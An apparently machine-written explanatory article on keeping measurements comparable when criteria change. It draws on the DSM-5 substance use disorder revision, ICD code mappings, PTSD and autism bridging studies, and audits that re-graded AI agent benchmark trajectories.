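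The survey adopted the new criteria before the full redesign. In August 2019, SAMHSA asked for approval of question changes related to DSM-5 (SAMHSA, 2019), while work on the redesign continued separately. The survey then assessed substance use disorders under DSM-5 for all of 2020. The pandemic forced changes in how interviewers collected data that year, and in *2020 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) Releases*, SAMHSA tells users not to compare the 2020 estimates with those of any other year. The 2021 survey mixed web and in-person interviews, and *2021 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH)* (SAMHSA, 2022) rules out comparisons with 2020 or earlier. In the published series alone, the new criteria, the pandemic and the new way of interviewing all appear at about the same time.

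*Implications of the shift to DSM-5 for alcohol use disorder prevalence estimates* (Bailey, Quinn and McHugh, 2024) isolates the effect of changing from DSM-IV to DSM-5. The published rate of alcohol use disorder was between 5.3% and 5.9% from 2015 to 2019 and between 10.1% and 10.7% from 2020 to 2022, although drinking had not increased. The 2020 survey had collected enough information to score the same respondents under both editions, and the rates were 5.4% under DSM-IV and 10.1% under DSM-5. Many of the additional cases were mild.

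Bailey and colleagues conclude that the change in measurement probably explains at least part of the jump. Their figures suggest that the change explains most of the jump, because the DSM-IV rate for 2020 lies within the range of the previous five years. Disruption to the 2020 survey could still have masked some real change.

Their comparison was possible because the 2020 data still supported a DSM-IV diagnosis. The 2016 report had advised the agency to leave legal problems out of the DSM-5 calculation but keep the question in the survey, so that analysts could still produce both estimates.

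The same comparison shows how inaccurate re-scoring incomplete records can be. Re-scoring the old answers under DSM-5 gave about 15% more cases, but the 2020 data gave 87% more. Compton, Einstein and Han (2024), in *12-month Prevalence Estimates of Substance Use Disorders*, attribute some of the increase in substance use disorders to craving, which the old answers did not cover. Differences in the questions or respondents between the two periods may explain some of the rest. If the agency had raised its old figures by 15%, most of the gap between them and the 2020 figures would have remained.

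### Three re-grades of tau2-bench

Many AI benchmarks save complete trajectories, which are step-by-step records of what an agent wrote and did. The customer-service test tau2-bench includes a command for grading saved trajectories again. It replays the recorded actions in a fresh copy of the simulated environment and checks the result against the current criteria.

In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Yangze Liu re-graded public trajectory files under four builds of the software, without running any agent or calling any model. Three sets of results changed, and users got a different amount of warning about each.

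| | Banking tasks | Airline tasks | Telecom tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Changelog warned that scores were not comparable | Changelog listed the fixes without such a warning | No error message |
| Cause | Corrected grading code | New criteria for 14 of 50 tasks | Misread type of recording in four files |
| Verdicts | No pass became a fail | 77 of 800 changed, in both directions | Not itemised |
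| Scores | Upward only | Between −7 and +2.5 points | Down by 59 to 82 points |
| Ranking | 4 of 136 pairs reversed; one model rose from ninth to a tie for fifth | GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed places | Not compared |

The banking re-grade is the best practice of the three, since the maintainers announced it and published the scores from before and after.

In the airline re-grade, nearly one verdict in ten changed, but the scores shifted only slightly because changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out. A small shift in scores is therefore weak evidence that few verdicts changed. Re-grading only some of the old files is a greater danger, because the scores then look like one series but follow two sets of criteria.

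The telecom scores were wrong because the command failed to recognise four files from "solo" mode, which need the customer's tools to be replayed. The command identified solo files by one agent name, and these four had a closely related name. It therefore rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, and every call to one returned "not found". A recent change had let the replay continue after such failures, so the command issued a warning for each call and still printed a score. One score dropped from 0.99 to 0.17. A companion file with the expected name kept its recorded score, which confirmed the cause. By 3 November 2026 a volunteer had proposed a fix, but the maintainers had not adopted it.

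Liu concludes that grading a saved trajectory again is a new measurement, with its own errors. The trajectory records what the agent did, but the score still depends on the criteria, the code and whether the code reads an old file correctly. For example, the first version of Liu's own audit missed 73 episodes that another leaderboard had graded because its detection rule was too simple, and Liu had to publish a correction.

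### Episodes that no grader had seen

That other leaderboard was the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which tests many agents with shared software and publishes its logs. One of its tests is the airline part of TAU-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. TAU-bench grades an episode only when it formally ends, for example when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. HAL's general-purpose agent often sent a closing message and quit before that happened, so the grader ran on only 51% of its episodes, and HAL stored the others as failures. The grader ran on 98% of episodes for an agent built specifically for the benchmark.

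Liu graded the missing episodes from the logs. On the 41 tasks that query or change the database, the general agent's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, and a 13-point gap between the two agents became a tie. When the two agents' 27 archived runs were compared in pairs, the ranking reversed in 48 of the 351 pairs.

When a task only requires looking something up, the benchmark passes the agent whenever it leaves the database unchanged. Most of the gain came from these tasks, so the size of the correction depends partly on this lenient rule. On tasks that require a change to the database, the general agent's pass rate rose only from 28% to 33%. The evidence for the correction is stronger on these tasks, because the agent had made the required change in all 23 newly passed episodes.

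The logs also listed the grader's actions as the agent's, because the grader found the right final state by performing the correct actions in the agent's own environment. These additions appear in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the log shows a complete and correct solution even though the agent had used no tools. When Liu replayed the stored actions for tasks with at least two steps, they reproduced the recorded result in 70% of cases, and in 92% once the grader's actions were removed. Anyone who re-scored the uncleaned logs under a new rubric would have been scoring the grader's actions along with the agent's.

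HAL's cost figures were also unreliable. The software counted some calls to a model twice, which exactly doubled the usage totals in 70 of 134 runs. One run listed at $149.98 had really cost $74.99.

HAL's maintainers confirmed all three problems within five weeks and added notices to the website. They did not change the archived records, so people who had already downloaded the files or copied a score could not learn about the errors from the files. Liu suggests adding a machine-readable list of known errors to the archive.

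### What to store

A laboratory that expects to revise an evaluation should keep at least the following for every case:

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Full transcript, with the prompts and settings | Applying criteria that nobody had thought of at the time |
| Tool outputs and the final state of the environment | Checking what the agent achieved without relying on a replay |
| Version of the grader, with its exact prompt and rubric | Reproducing the old verdict before changing anything |
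| Verdict on each criterion, with the grader's reason | Changing a threshold or dropping a criterion without grading again |
| Author of each log line: agent, simulated user, grader or harness | Scoring only what the agent did |
| Status of the case: graded, not graded or not asked | Keeping gaps apart from failures |

The grader's reasons are easy to leave out of the record, but they help when someone disputes a verdict. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) stores a reason beside every label in a benchmark for checking claims in AI-written research reports. When an AI checker disagrees with a label, it must submit evidence, and an auditor compares this with the stored reason before deciding whether to issue a new label. In a trial, human experts' accuracy on hidden claims with known answers rose from 60.8% to 90.9% over four rounds. The experts also saw the work of increasingly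 capable AI checkers, so the stored reasons may explain only part of the improvement.

Keeping transcripts costs little, because text takes up little space and the laboratory has already paid to run the model. Liu's audit took a few days. Copies of entire simulated computers take up more space, and human graders are expensive, so a laboratory may prefer to re-score a sample first. In surveys, every extra question takes up respondents' time, which is a reason to keep an obsolete question for only a few years of overlap.

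Privacy matters more when the transcripts come from real users. SAMHSA releases a public file of survey data even though its respondents report illegal drug use, but fixed answers are easier to make anonymous than free conversation. If a laboratory must delete conversations after a set period, it can still keep the verdicts on each criterion. It could then rescore old cases with new thresholds, but not with added criteria.

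Some safety transcripts contain working instructions for an attack, and publishing them would be dangerous. Restricting access to them is better than deleting them, provided the restriction works. HAL encrypts its logs with a fixed passphrase that appears in a script on its website, so anyone can read them. That is adequate for records of airline bookings but not for instructions on making a weapon. However, effective restrictions would also keep out people like Liu, an outsider who found HAL's errors by reading public logs. A laboratory that restricts access to its transcripts should therefore let some outside auditors read them, or similar errors may stay hidden.

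Better storage doesn't help if the information was never collected. The drug survey asked only people who had drunk on at least six days in the past year about alcohol disorders, so lighter drinkers have no answers to score. DB Recovery Resources' *Survey change sheds light on iatrogenic OUD* describes a larger gap. The survey used to skip the questions on opioid use disorder for people who took opioids as prescribed. The estimated number of people with the disorder was 1.6 million in 2019 and 6.1 million in 2022, after the survey began asking them. The criteria and the interview method also changed in that period, so the skip rule doesn't account for the whole difference. But re-scoring the 2019 answers could not have identified people who were never asked the questions.

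In such cases evaluators can publish a range, as the survey's answers made possible for craving, or use an estimate from another source and say that they did. AI laboratories that still have the old model can instead run it again and record the missing information.

### Checks on a re-score

Most of the errors in this section produced believable numbers, so a glance at the new scores would not have caught them. A few inexpensive checks would have caught most of them:

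- Reproduce the old scores with the old grader before applying the new one. Liu ran the benchmark's grader at the point where each HAL airline episode had ended, and got the recorded result for all 1,951 graded episodes.
- Include some records whose scores should not change, such as the telecom file with the expected agent name.
- Count the tool calls that fail or return something different during a replay, and stop the re-score if there are too many. This would have caught the telecom error.
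- State what share of the cases reached the grader. "30% success, 51% graded" would have warned HAL's readers.
- Apply new code and new criteria separately as well as together, to find out which of them moved the scores.
- Publish every changed verdict, in both directions, and have a person read a sample of them.
- Re-score every model in a table or none of them, and keep the old scores available under the old version number.

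## Mapping old categories to new ones

Analysts who have only the old labels can still work out which new labels each one might correspond to. They record the matches in a crosswalk, a table that maps each old category to one or more new ones. Writing a crosswalk requires little more than the two sets of definitions, so it is usually the easiest step after a revision.

### How to build a crosswalk

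*Cause-of-death data series to monitor cause-specific mortality across time and space* describes how researchers connect death statistics from successive revisions of the ICD. They make one table that lists, for each old code, every new code that shares some of its medical content, and a second table that lists the matching old codes for each new code. They then use both tables to find the smallest groups of old and new codes that cover the same content. For example, if a revision redistributes the cases from old codes 1 and 2 between new codes X and Y so that none of the four has an exact counterpart, the combined total for 1 and 2 can still continue as the combined total for X and Y.

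The best-documented examples come from the General Equivalence Mappings (GEMs), the official US files for translating between ICD-9-CM and ICD-10-CM. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, explains them in its manual *Diagnosis Code Set General Equivalence Mappings* (2015), and HHS, the US health department, explains them in its manual *General Equivalence Mappings Documentation for Technical Users*.

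| Relation | Example |
|---|---|
| One-to-one | "Salmonella meningitis" has one code in each edition |
| One-to-many | "Microscopic hematuria" in ICD-9-CM becomes either "benign essential" or "other" microscopic hematuria in ICD-10-CM |
| Many-to-one | Lacerations of the left and the right renal artery in ICD-10-CM both become "injury to renal artery" in ICD-9-CM |
| One to a combination | "Severe sepsis with septic shock" in ICD-10-CM needs two ICD-9-CM codes together |
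| No match | The ICD-10-CM code for blood type O, Rh positive has no ICD-9-CM counterpart |

A match can also be approximate, even between categories with the same name. ICD-9-CM and ICD-10-CM both have a category called "other specified bacterial diseases", but only the ICD-10-CM category includes rhinoscleroma, an infection of the nose, because ICD-9-CM gives that disease its own code. The contents of any "other" category depend on what the rest of the classification covers, so adding a new hazard to an AI taxonomy will probably change its "other harms" category too, even if nobody edits the definition.

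A crosswalk therefore needs one column for the matching codes and another for how closely their meanings match. *The Orphanet Nomenclature and Classification of Rare Diseases for Improved Patient Recognition* describes a catalogue whose maintainers mark each link to another classification as exact, from a broader term to a narrower one, or some other relation. Users can then keep only the exact links if they need to.

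### From abuse and dependence to a single disorder

The merged disorder in DSM-5 has three grades: mild (two or three criteria), moderate (four or five) and severe (six or more). Under DSM-IV, people who met at least three of the criteria for dependence could not also be diagnosed with abuse.

A crosswalk between the criteria is simple. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses* sets the seven dependence criteria beside the DSM-5 list, which contains all of them, three of the four abuse criteria and craving. A crosswalk between the diagnoses is much less tidy, as the rules for alcohol show:

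| DSM-IV diagnosis | DSM-5 criteria the person could meet | Possible DSM-5 result |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | 3 to 11 | Mild, moderate or severe |
| Abuse | 0 to 6 | Anything from no disorder to severe |
| None | 0 to 3 | No disorder or mild |

A drinker diagnosed with abuse under DSM-IV might meet the three abuse criteria that DSM-5 kept, two dependence criteria and craving. Meeting these six criteria counts as a severe disorder in DSM-5, while someone with dependence who meets only three criteria has a mild one. Translating "abuse" as mild and "dependence" as severe would rank these two people in the wrong order.

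The bottom row matters because of "diagnostic orphans", people who met two dependence criteria and no abuse criteria, like drinker B in the earlier example, and so got no diagnosis under DSM-IV. *DSM-5 Criteria for Substance Use Disorders*, in which the group that revised the criteria explained its decisions, notes that orphans may be more seriously ill than people diagnosed with abuse. Nearly half of abuse diagnoses were based on a single criterion, most often use in hazardous situations.

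A crosswalk that lists only diagnoses leaves out people who had some symptoms but no diagnosis under the old criteria, although many of them can qualify for one under the new criteria. A crosswalk for an AI hazard taxonomy has the same gap if it lists only types of harmful answer. It also needs a row for answers that were classed as harmless under the old version.

### Choosing the DSM-5 threshold that matches DSM-IV

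The DSM-5 revisers found no natural point at which heavy use becomes a disorder, so they looked for the threshold that would diagnose about as many people as DSM-IV abuse and dependence combined, and as nearly as possible the same people. In a national sample of 20,836 drinkers, 10% had a DSM-IV diagnosis. The figure was 11% with a DSM-5 threshold of two criteria and 6% with a threshold of three, but both thresholds agreed equally well with DSM-IV on who had a disorder (kappa = 0.73).

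Kappa equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so the rates and kappa together show roughly how many people changed category. Working backwards from the rounded figures gives these numbers for every 100 drinkers:

| DSM-5 threshold | Diagnosed under both editions | DSM-IV only | DSM-5 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two criteria | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Three criteria | 6 | 4 | 0 |

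With a threshold of two, the number of cases rises by one, but five people's classifications change. With a threshold of three, only four people's classifications change, and all four lose a diagnosis. Kappa isn't enough to choose between them, because the choice depends on whether stable totals matter more than stable individual diagnoses.

The revisers set the threshold at two criteria. In their data from a clinical sample, a threshold of three matched DSM-IV slightly better for alcohol, cocaine and heroin, both in the number of cases and in agreement (kappa). In the other samples, however, a threshold of three would have removed at least a quarter of the cases.

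Researchers who had tested treatments on people with DSM-IV dependence wanted to know which DSM-5 patients resembled their old ones. *Crosswalk between DSM-IV dependence and DSM-5 substance use disorders* (2013) compared thresholds of three to six DSM-5 criteria to find the closest match. The data came from a national survey that included 23,013 alcohol users and 1,622 cannabis users, but only 271 cocaine users and 264 opioid users. A threshold of four criteria matched dependence best for alcohol, cocaine and opioids, and a threshold of six matched best for cannabis.

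At these thresholds, sensitivity and positive predictive value generally exceeded 85%, or 75% for cannabis. Sensitivity is the share of people with dependence who met the threshold, and positive predictive value is the share of people who met the threshold who had dependence. The thresholds are accurate enough for deciding whether an old treatment trial is relevant to a group of patients, but they could still misclassify around one patient in seven.

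Between 2016 and 2019, clinicians interviewed 588 adult substance users and diagnosed each one under both editions. The table shows the results beside the 2013 thresholds.

| Substance | Best DSM-5 threshold for dependence, 2013 | Kappa: any DSM-IV diagnosis and any DSM-5 disorder | Kappa: DSM-IV dependence and any DSM-5 disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 4 criteria | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Cannabis | 6 criteria | 0.75 | 0.63 |
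| Cocaine | 4 criteria | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Opioids (kappa for prescription opioids) | 4 criteria | 0.96 | 0.90 |

When the researchers left out mild DSM-5 disorders, agreement with dependence rose above 0.8 for every substance. This supports a threshold of four for alcohol, cocaine and opioids. The best threshold for cannabis is less certain. Cannabis had the lowest agreement in the table, probably because DSM-5 added cannabis withdrawal as a criterion, which many heavy users meet. A threshold of four still worked well for cannabis in this sample, and it gave better agreement than a threshold of two in a 2021 national survey. The threshold of six may therefore suit the 2013 sample better than other samples.

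The attempt to keep the totals stable worked less well in that 2021 survey. Compton and colleagues found that the four kinds of disorder were 1.6 to 2.6 times as common under DSM-5 as under DSM-IV. Without the craving criterion, they were still 1.3 to 2.1 times as common. Most of the remaining excess came from orphans. All 1,559 people in the survey who had an alcohol use disorder under DSM-5 only met exactly two of the old dependence criteria, and more than half met no other DSM-5 criterion. The revisers had called fears of "millions more" diagnoses unfounded if clinicians followed the rules.

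### The official maps between editions of the ICD

The GEMs show how much a crosswalk has to record when there are thousands of categories. Each row contains a source code, a target code and five digits, which HHS calls flags and explains one by one:

- **Approximate:** 0 if the two codes are equivalent, 1 if they are not.
- **No map:** 1 if the source code has no acceptable translation.
- **Combination:** 1 if the translation needs several codes together.
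- **Scenario and choice list:** two digits that show which codes belong together in a combination.

The row for an obstructed bile duct ends in 00000 when the translation runs from ICD-9-CM, because the old and new codes mean the same thing. Severe sepsis with septic shock takes two rows, which end in 10111 and 10112. These digits mean that a translation exists but is approximate, and that the user has to take one code from each of two lists.

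The mapping between ICD-9-CM and ICD-10-CM consists of two files, one for each direction, and neither is the inverse of the other. ICD-9-CM has about 14,500 codes and ICD-10-CM about 70,000. Each file contains every code in the edition it translates from, but only those codes in the other edition that are plausible translations. For example, the backward file translates a laceration of the right renal artery from ICD-10-CM into "injury to renal artery" in ICD-9-CM. The forward file then translates that code into "unspecified injury of unspecified renal artery", because the ICD-9-CM code does not specify which artery was injured or how.

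Mapping old codes to new ones can also lose detail. ICD-9-CM had seven codes for primary tuberculosis, depending on how doctors had confirmed it, and ICD-10-CM has one. In psychiatry, the ICD-10-CM category of delusional disorders maps back to three older codes: simple paranoid state, delusional disorder and paraphrenia.

CMS says that "GEMs are not crosswalks", meaning that they don't force each code into a single match. Users have to choose among the candidate matches for their own purpose. CMS also describes reverse lookup, in which the user searches the target column of the backward file. For renal artery injuries, this finds the separate codes for left and right lacerations that the forward file leaves out. An analyst who wants to find every new code that might contain old cases should therefore search both files.

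Few codes match exactly between revisions. In *Beyond General Equivalency Mappings (GEMs)*, Riordan reported that 5% of ICD-10 codes had an exact one-to-one match, 84% had only approximate matches and 10% had several. Simply counting targets makes the match look much better. *Assessing the impact of transitioning to 11th revision* counted 10,741 ICD-9-CM codes with one ICD-10-CM counterpart and 5,297 with several, so about two-thirds appeared to translate neatly. The two papers map codes in opposite directions, but together they show that a single target is often only the nearest one available.

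Mapping is also harder in some fields of medicine than in others. *Transition to international classification of disease version 10, clinical modification* describes a scheme in which a mapping is "convoluted" if codes in the two editions have complex connections in both directions. Becker's ASC, a trade publication, reported that researchers at the University of Illinois at Chicago found convoluted mappings for 36% of codes, ranging from 5% in hematology to 60% in obstetrics and injuries. An average across the whole ICD would overstate the difficulty for a hematologist and understate it for an obstetrician.

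When WHO released ICD-11 in 2018, it published tables mapping ICD-10 codes to ICD-11. *Leveraging Shannon Entropy to Validate the Transition between ICD-10 and ICD-11* used these tables to identify one-to-one and one-to-many relations between codes. *Assessing the impact of transitioning to 11th revision* derived a map from them for ICD-10-CM, the American version of ICD-10. Of 29,172 codes, 85% had one ICD-11 counterpart, 12% had several and 3% had none.

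ICD-11 also lets coders join several codes to describe one condition. A form of diabetes with a skin complication has a single code in ICD-10-CM but needs two in ICD-11, one for the diabetes and one for the skin lesions. A program that expects one code per diagnosis could drop one of them. *ICD-11 and diabetes* cites a Canadian assessment of more than 100 national health indicators, most of which had equivalents in ICD-11. Some conditions needed joined codes, though, and others matched only entries in the underlying database that countries don't use for reporting. The article recommends coding in both editions for a transitional period.

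### Three tests of a crosswalk

**Coverage** is the share of categories that have at least one counterpart. Each direction needs its own figure, because a crosswalk can match every old category to a new one and still leave some new categories unmatched.

A **round-trip test** checks whether mapping an old category to the new system and back returns only that category. The first flag in the GEMs includes this test, because HHS allows a 0 only when two equivalent codes translate solely to each other in both files.

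**Agreement on real cases** compares the crosswalk's translations with the labels that graders give the same cases under the new criteria. The 2013 study of dependence made this comparison for people. This test is the only one that needs data and the only one that can catch wrong matches in a plausible table. Errors often cluster, so one overall agreement figure isn't enough. Counselor (2016), a magazine for addiction professionals, reported that DSM-5 and ICD-10 agreed on nearly everyone with no disorder or a severe one, but much less on people in between.

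Coverage and the round trip are easy to try on an AI hazard taxonomy. In the invented taxonomy below, versions 1 and 2 each have six categories of harmful answers.

| Version 1 | Harmful answers on file | Version 2 | Closeness | Returns only to itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 20 | Violent crime | Exact | Yes |
| Weapons | 30 | Mass-casualty weapons, or conventional weapons | New categories are narrower | Yes |
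| Hacking | 70 | Hacking and fraud | New category is broader | No, could return as fraud |
| Fraud | 50 | Hacking and fraud | New category is broader | No, could return as hacking |
| Self-harm | 10 | Self-harm, now including the promotion of eating disorders | New category is broader | Yes |
| Profanity | 20 | None | No match | No |
| None | – | Evading human oversight | No match | – |

Five of the six old categories have a counterpart, so forward coverage is 83%. Backward coverage is also 83%, because only "evading human oversight" has no predecessor. Three of the six old categories pass the round trip.

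"Weapons" passes the round-trip test because both of its successors map back to it. But if the trip starts from version 2, "mass-casualty weapons" maps to "weapons" and could return as "conventional weapons". Split categories pass when the trip starts from the old version, and merged categories pass when it starts from the new one, so a laboratory should run the test both ways. "Self-harm" passes in both directions even though its definition has widened. The test follows links between names and can't detect a change of meaning, so the closeness column is still needed.

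Counting categories also doesn't show how many cases each one contains. Of the 200 harmful answers on file, 90% belong to a category that has a counterpart, but only 30% belong to one that passes the round trip, because hacking and fraud are common. The laboratory can still keep much of the record comparable with the method from the death statistics. The violent crime category is unchanged, the two new weapons categories add up to the old one, and the old hacking and fraud categories add up to the new one. Together, these three series cover 170 of the 200 answers. This works only if the graders apply the definitions as written and the rule for choosing between categories stays the same.

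### The same crosswalk can go with opposite shifts

A crosswalk relates labels but doesn't show how many cases moved. The rules for alcohol disorders show which people can gain or lose a diagnosis, but the net change depends on how many people are in each group. Orphans raise the total, and people who met only one criterion, for abuse, lower it.

That balance differs greatly between populations. In the 2020 US drug survey, Bailey and colleagues found nearly twice as many people with an alcohol use disorder under DSM-5 as under DSM-IV. Another US survey, of 36,309 adults, showed only a modest increase for alcohol and a decrease for cannabis and cocaine. Among Lebanese college students who drank, the rate fell from 65% under DSM-IV to 35% under DSM-5, with a kappa of 0.41. *The impact of DSM classification changes* attributes the drop to the many students who met criteria for abuse only, who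 outnumbered the orphans. All three studies compared the same two sets of criteria, although the surveys asked about them differently.

The effect of changing criteria can also differ between groups within one country. *Identification of cannabis use disorder* studied 39,973 Americans who had used cannabis in the past year. It compared the full DSM-5 list with the nine criteria that earlier surveys covered, which leave out craving and withdrawal. Under the full list, 30.5% of users had a disorder, including 7.9% with a mild one that the shorter list missed. Adding craving and withdrawal was more likely to produce a diagnosis or make it more severe among younger people and people without private insurance, and less likely among women and older people. A correction based on the average user would therefore distort comparisons between these groups.

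In the invented taxonomy, the crosswalk shows that the 30 answers about weapons belong in two new categories, but not how many belong in each. Anywhere from none to all 30 could concern mass-casualty weapons, so a laboratory that sets a stricter limit for such weapons would have to grade the answers again.

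## Scoring the same cases under both versions

A crosswalk shows which verdicts could change, and a bridging study measures how many do. Evaluators can score the same stored records under both versions, as US statisticians did with death records from 1996. If the questions or tasks have changed, evaluators have to examine the same subjects twice instead. This is less precise because people and AI models don't always respond the same way twice, so some verdicts will differ for that reason alone.

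### Net change, gross change, kappa and the McNemar test

Suppose a laboratory scores 1,000 stored transcripts under the old and new versions of a rubric for harmful answers. Each version flags 100 transcripts, but only 70 transcripts are in both groups.

| | New version flags | New version passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version flags | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Old version passes | 30 | 870 | 900 |
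| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The revision removed the flag from 30 transcripts and added it to 30 others. That changed 60 verdicts but left the total number of flags the same, so someone who saw only the totals would think the revision had done nothing.

A net change of zero can also hide opposite shifts in different models. Suppose half of the transcripts come from model A and half from model B, and the old version flagged 50 from each. If A loses 25 flags and gains 5 under the new version, its failure rate falls from 10% to 6%, while B's rises from 10% to 14%. The laboratory should therefore make this table for each model as well as for the whole set.

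The two versions agree on 940 transcripts, or 94%. This figure is high partly because both versions pass most transcripts. Two versions that flagged 100 transcripts each, with none in common, would still agree on 80%. If the two sets of verdicts were unrelated, both versions would flag 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of transcripts and both would pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67.

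There is no settled view on whether a kappa of 0.67 is good. It counts as "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale, which *Measuring Veterinarian Professions' Readiness for Interprofessional Learning* reproduces, but only "moderate" on McHugh's scale, which *Detection of lymphoproliferative disease virus in Iowa Wild Turkeys* uses. Kappa also depends on how common the flags are. If each version flagged 500 transcripts and they still differed on 60, kappa would be 0.88. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives a more extreme example where two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes. Kappa was 0.18 when nearly all the shared verdicts were "yes" and 0.77 when they were evenly split. A laboratory that reports kappa should also publish the four counts.

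The McNemar test uses only the changed verdicts and tests whether more of them went in one direction than chance would explain. If *b* transcripts lost a flag and *c* gained one, the test statistic is (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In the example, the statistic is zero. If 15 transcripts had lost a flag and 45 had gained one, it would be 30² / 60 = 15, which is strong evidence that the new version flags more transcripts. Kappa would still be about 0.67, because it doesn't measure the direction of a shift. A non-significant McNemar result doesn't mean that the two versions agree, since the test doesn't measure how many verdicts changed.

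### Soldiers who answered two checklists

The criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) changed substantially in DSM-5. Researchers often estimate how common PTSD is with the PTSD Checklist, a questionnaire on which people rate how much each symptom has bothered them. A symptom counts if it is rated at least "moderate". Under DSM-IV, probable PTSD required at least one symptom of reliving the event, three of avoidance and two of being constantly on edge. DSM-5 split the avoidance group in two, so a person now needs at least one symptom of avoidance and two from a new group of negative thoughts and moods. It also added three symptoms, for a total of 20.

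These changes can exclude some people who met the old rule and include others who did not. Someone who has lost interest in hobbies, feels distant from others and is emotionally numb, but does not avoid reminders of the event, could meet only the old rule. Someone who avoids memories of the event, blames herself for it and feels constant guilt could meet only the new one.

Hoge, Riviere and colleagues (2014), in *The prevalence of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in US combat soldiers*, gave both checklists to 1,822 soldiers. According to Healio's *DSM-5 PTSD screening may miss previously diagnosed soldiers* (2014), there were two forms of the survey, which differed only in the order of the checklists. Military Times (2014) reported the counts. Under DSM-IV, 221 soldiers had probable PTSD, and under DSM-5, 216 did. But 67 of the 221 did not meet the new criteria, and 59 of the 216 had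 not met the old ones. The net change was −5 and the gross change 126. These counts imply a kappa of roughly 0.67, about the same as in the invented example. (They don't add up exactly, probably because some soldiers left one checklist incomplete.)

A later study may have found about the same level of agreement but calculated it differently. *Comparing the prevalence of probable DSM-IV and DSM-5 posttraumatic stress disorder* (2022) found 91.3% agreement among 1,171 US veterans and contrasted it with 55% among the soldiers. The 55% is the share of soldiers who had PTSD on both checklists, out of those who had it on at least one. If the calculation includes soldiers who had it on neither, agreement is about 93%.

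LeardMann, McMaster and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Checklist Instruments*, ran a larger test, giving both checklists to 1,921 current and former members of the US military in random order and at least 21 web pages apart. The old checklist and criteria identified 295 people as having PTSD, and the new ones identified 286. Sixty people lost the diagnosis under the new version and 51 gained it. Agreement between the two versions, measured by kappa, was 0.77.

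The order in which participants answered the checklists affected the number of cases more than the edition did. In all four groups, the checklist answered first produced more cases, with a total of 309 on first checklists and 272 on second ones. Among people who answered the old checklist first, it produced 165 cases and the new one produced 142. Among those who answered the new checklist first, it produced 144 cases and the old one produced 130. If the researchers had used only one order, they could have concluded either that DSM-5 lowered the rate of PTSD by 14% or that it raised it by 11%, depending on the order they chose.

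LeardMann and colleagues also applied each edition's rules to the answers on the other checklist, which helps to separate the effect of new rules from that of new questions:

| People with probable PTSD | Old checklist | New checklist |
|---|---|---|
| DSM-IV rules | 295 | 316 |
| DSM-5 rules | 258 | 286 |

Under the DSM-IV rules, the new checklist identified 21 more people than the old one. Switching to the DSM-5 rules then removed 30, leaving the small net change of −9. Some of these differences may be due to chance, and the figure of 258 is probably too low because the old checklist lacks the three added symptoms.

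The 111 changed diagnoses can't all be due to DSM-5. When the researchers applied the DSM-IV rules to both checklists, kappa was 0.80, barely higher than the 0.77 they found when the rules also changed. About half of the participants also answered two of the old questions twice, with identical wording each time. Agreement between their first and second answers was only 0.75 and 0.77, no higher than for many of the reworded questions. Much of the apparent reclassification therefore probably came from people answering differently the second time.

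LeardMann and colleagues concluded that the military could change checklists and still monitor trends. Hoge, who worked on both studies, had earlier stressed that the two definitions did not identify the same individuals. Both conclusions fit the data, since stable totals are enough for monitoring a population but not for deciding who gets treatment. Many studies report only the totals. *Comparison of DSM-5 and proposed ICD-11 criteria for PTSD* lists seven studies that found no difference in prevalence between DSM-IV and DSM-5. Only four of them reported how well the editions agreed on individuals, and all four found high agreement.

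### Children's records under two definitions of autism

The CDC's autism monitoring network avoids the problem of repeated answers by working from records. Its staff search the health and school files of eight-year-olds for signs of autism and combine the relevant evaluations into one record per child. Trained clinicians then read the record and decide whether the child meets the definition. For 2014, clinicians applied both the DSM-IV-TR and DSM-5 definitions to the records (Baio, Wiggins and colleagues, 2018, *Prevalence of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children Aged 8 Years*). Software delays limited the comparison to 81% of the population covered, or 263,775 children.

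Of the 4,920 children who met either definition, 4,236 met both, 422 met only DSM-IV-TR and 262 met only DSM-5. Switching from DSM-IV-TR to DSM-5 reduced the number of cases by 160, or 3%, but changed the classification of 684 children. The McNemar statistic is about 37, so the fall, though small, is very unlikely to be due to chance. Kappa was 0.85 among the children whose records clinicians had reviewed. Including all 263,775 children, nearly all of whom met neither definition, would have raised it to about 0.92.

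The network also had pairs of clinicians independently score a random 10% of the records under the same definition. Kappa was 0.77 for DSM-IV-TR and 0.84 for DSM-5. Agreement between the two definitions was therefore at least as high as agreement between two clinicians using the same one. Without this check, a reader might have attributed all 684 differences to the new definition.

The overall result combines very different results for different states and groups of children. Under DSM-5 the count rose from 522 to 552 in Arkansas and fell from 111 to 97 in the part of Colorado that the comparison covered. Tennessee and North Carolina had almost the same net decrease, 5% to 6%, but agreement (kappa) was 0.72 in Tennessee and 0.93 in North Carolina. Among children with no earlier autism diagnosis or special-education classification, the number of cases fell by about a third, from 853 to 581.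 Agreement was much better for children who had one, partly because DSM-5 accepts an existing diagnosis.

The decrease was also larger among younger children. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children Aged 4 Years* reports the same comparison for 2014 at seven sites. 974 children met both definitions, 234 met only DSM-IV-TR and 29 met only DSM-5, so switching to DSM-5 reduced the number of cases by 17%. Applying the eight-year-olds' ratio to the four-year-olds would have missed most of that decrease.

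The CDC planned to base its estimates on DSM-5 starting in 2016 but to keep using the old definition in a limited area for a while. Such an overlap can show whether the gap between the two definitions changes as clinicians start using the new edition's terms in their records.

### How to design the study

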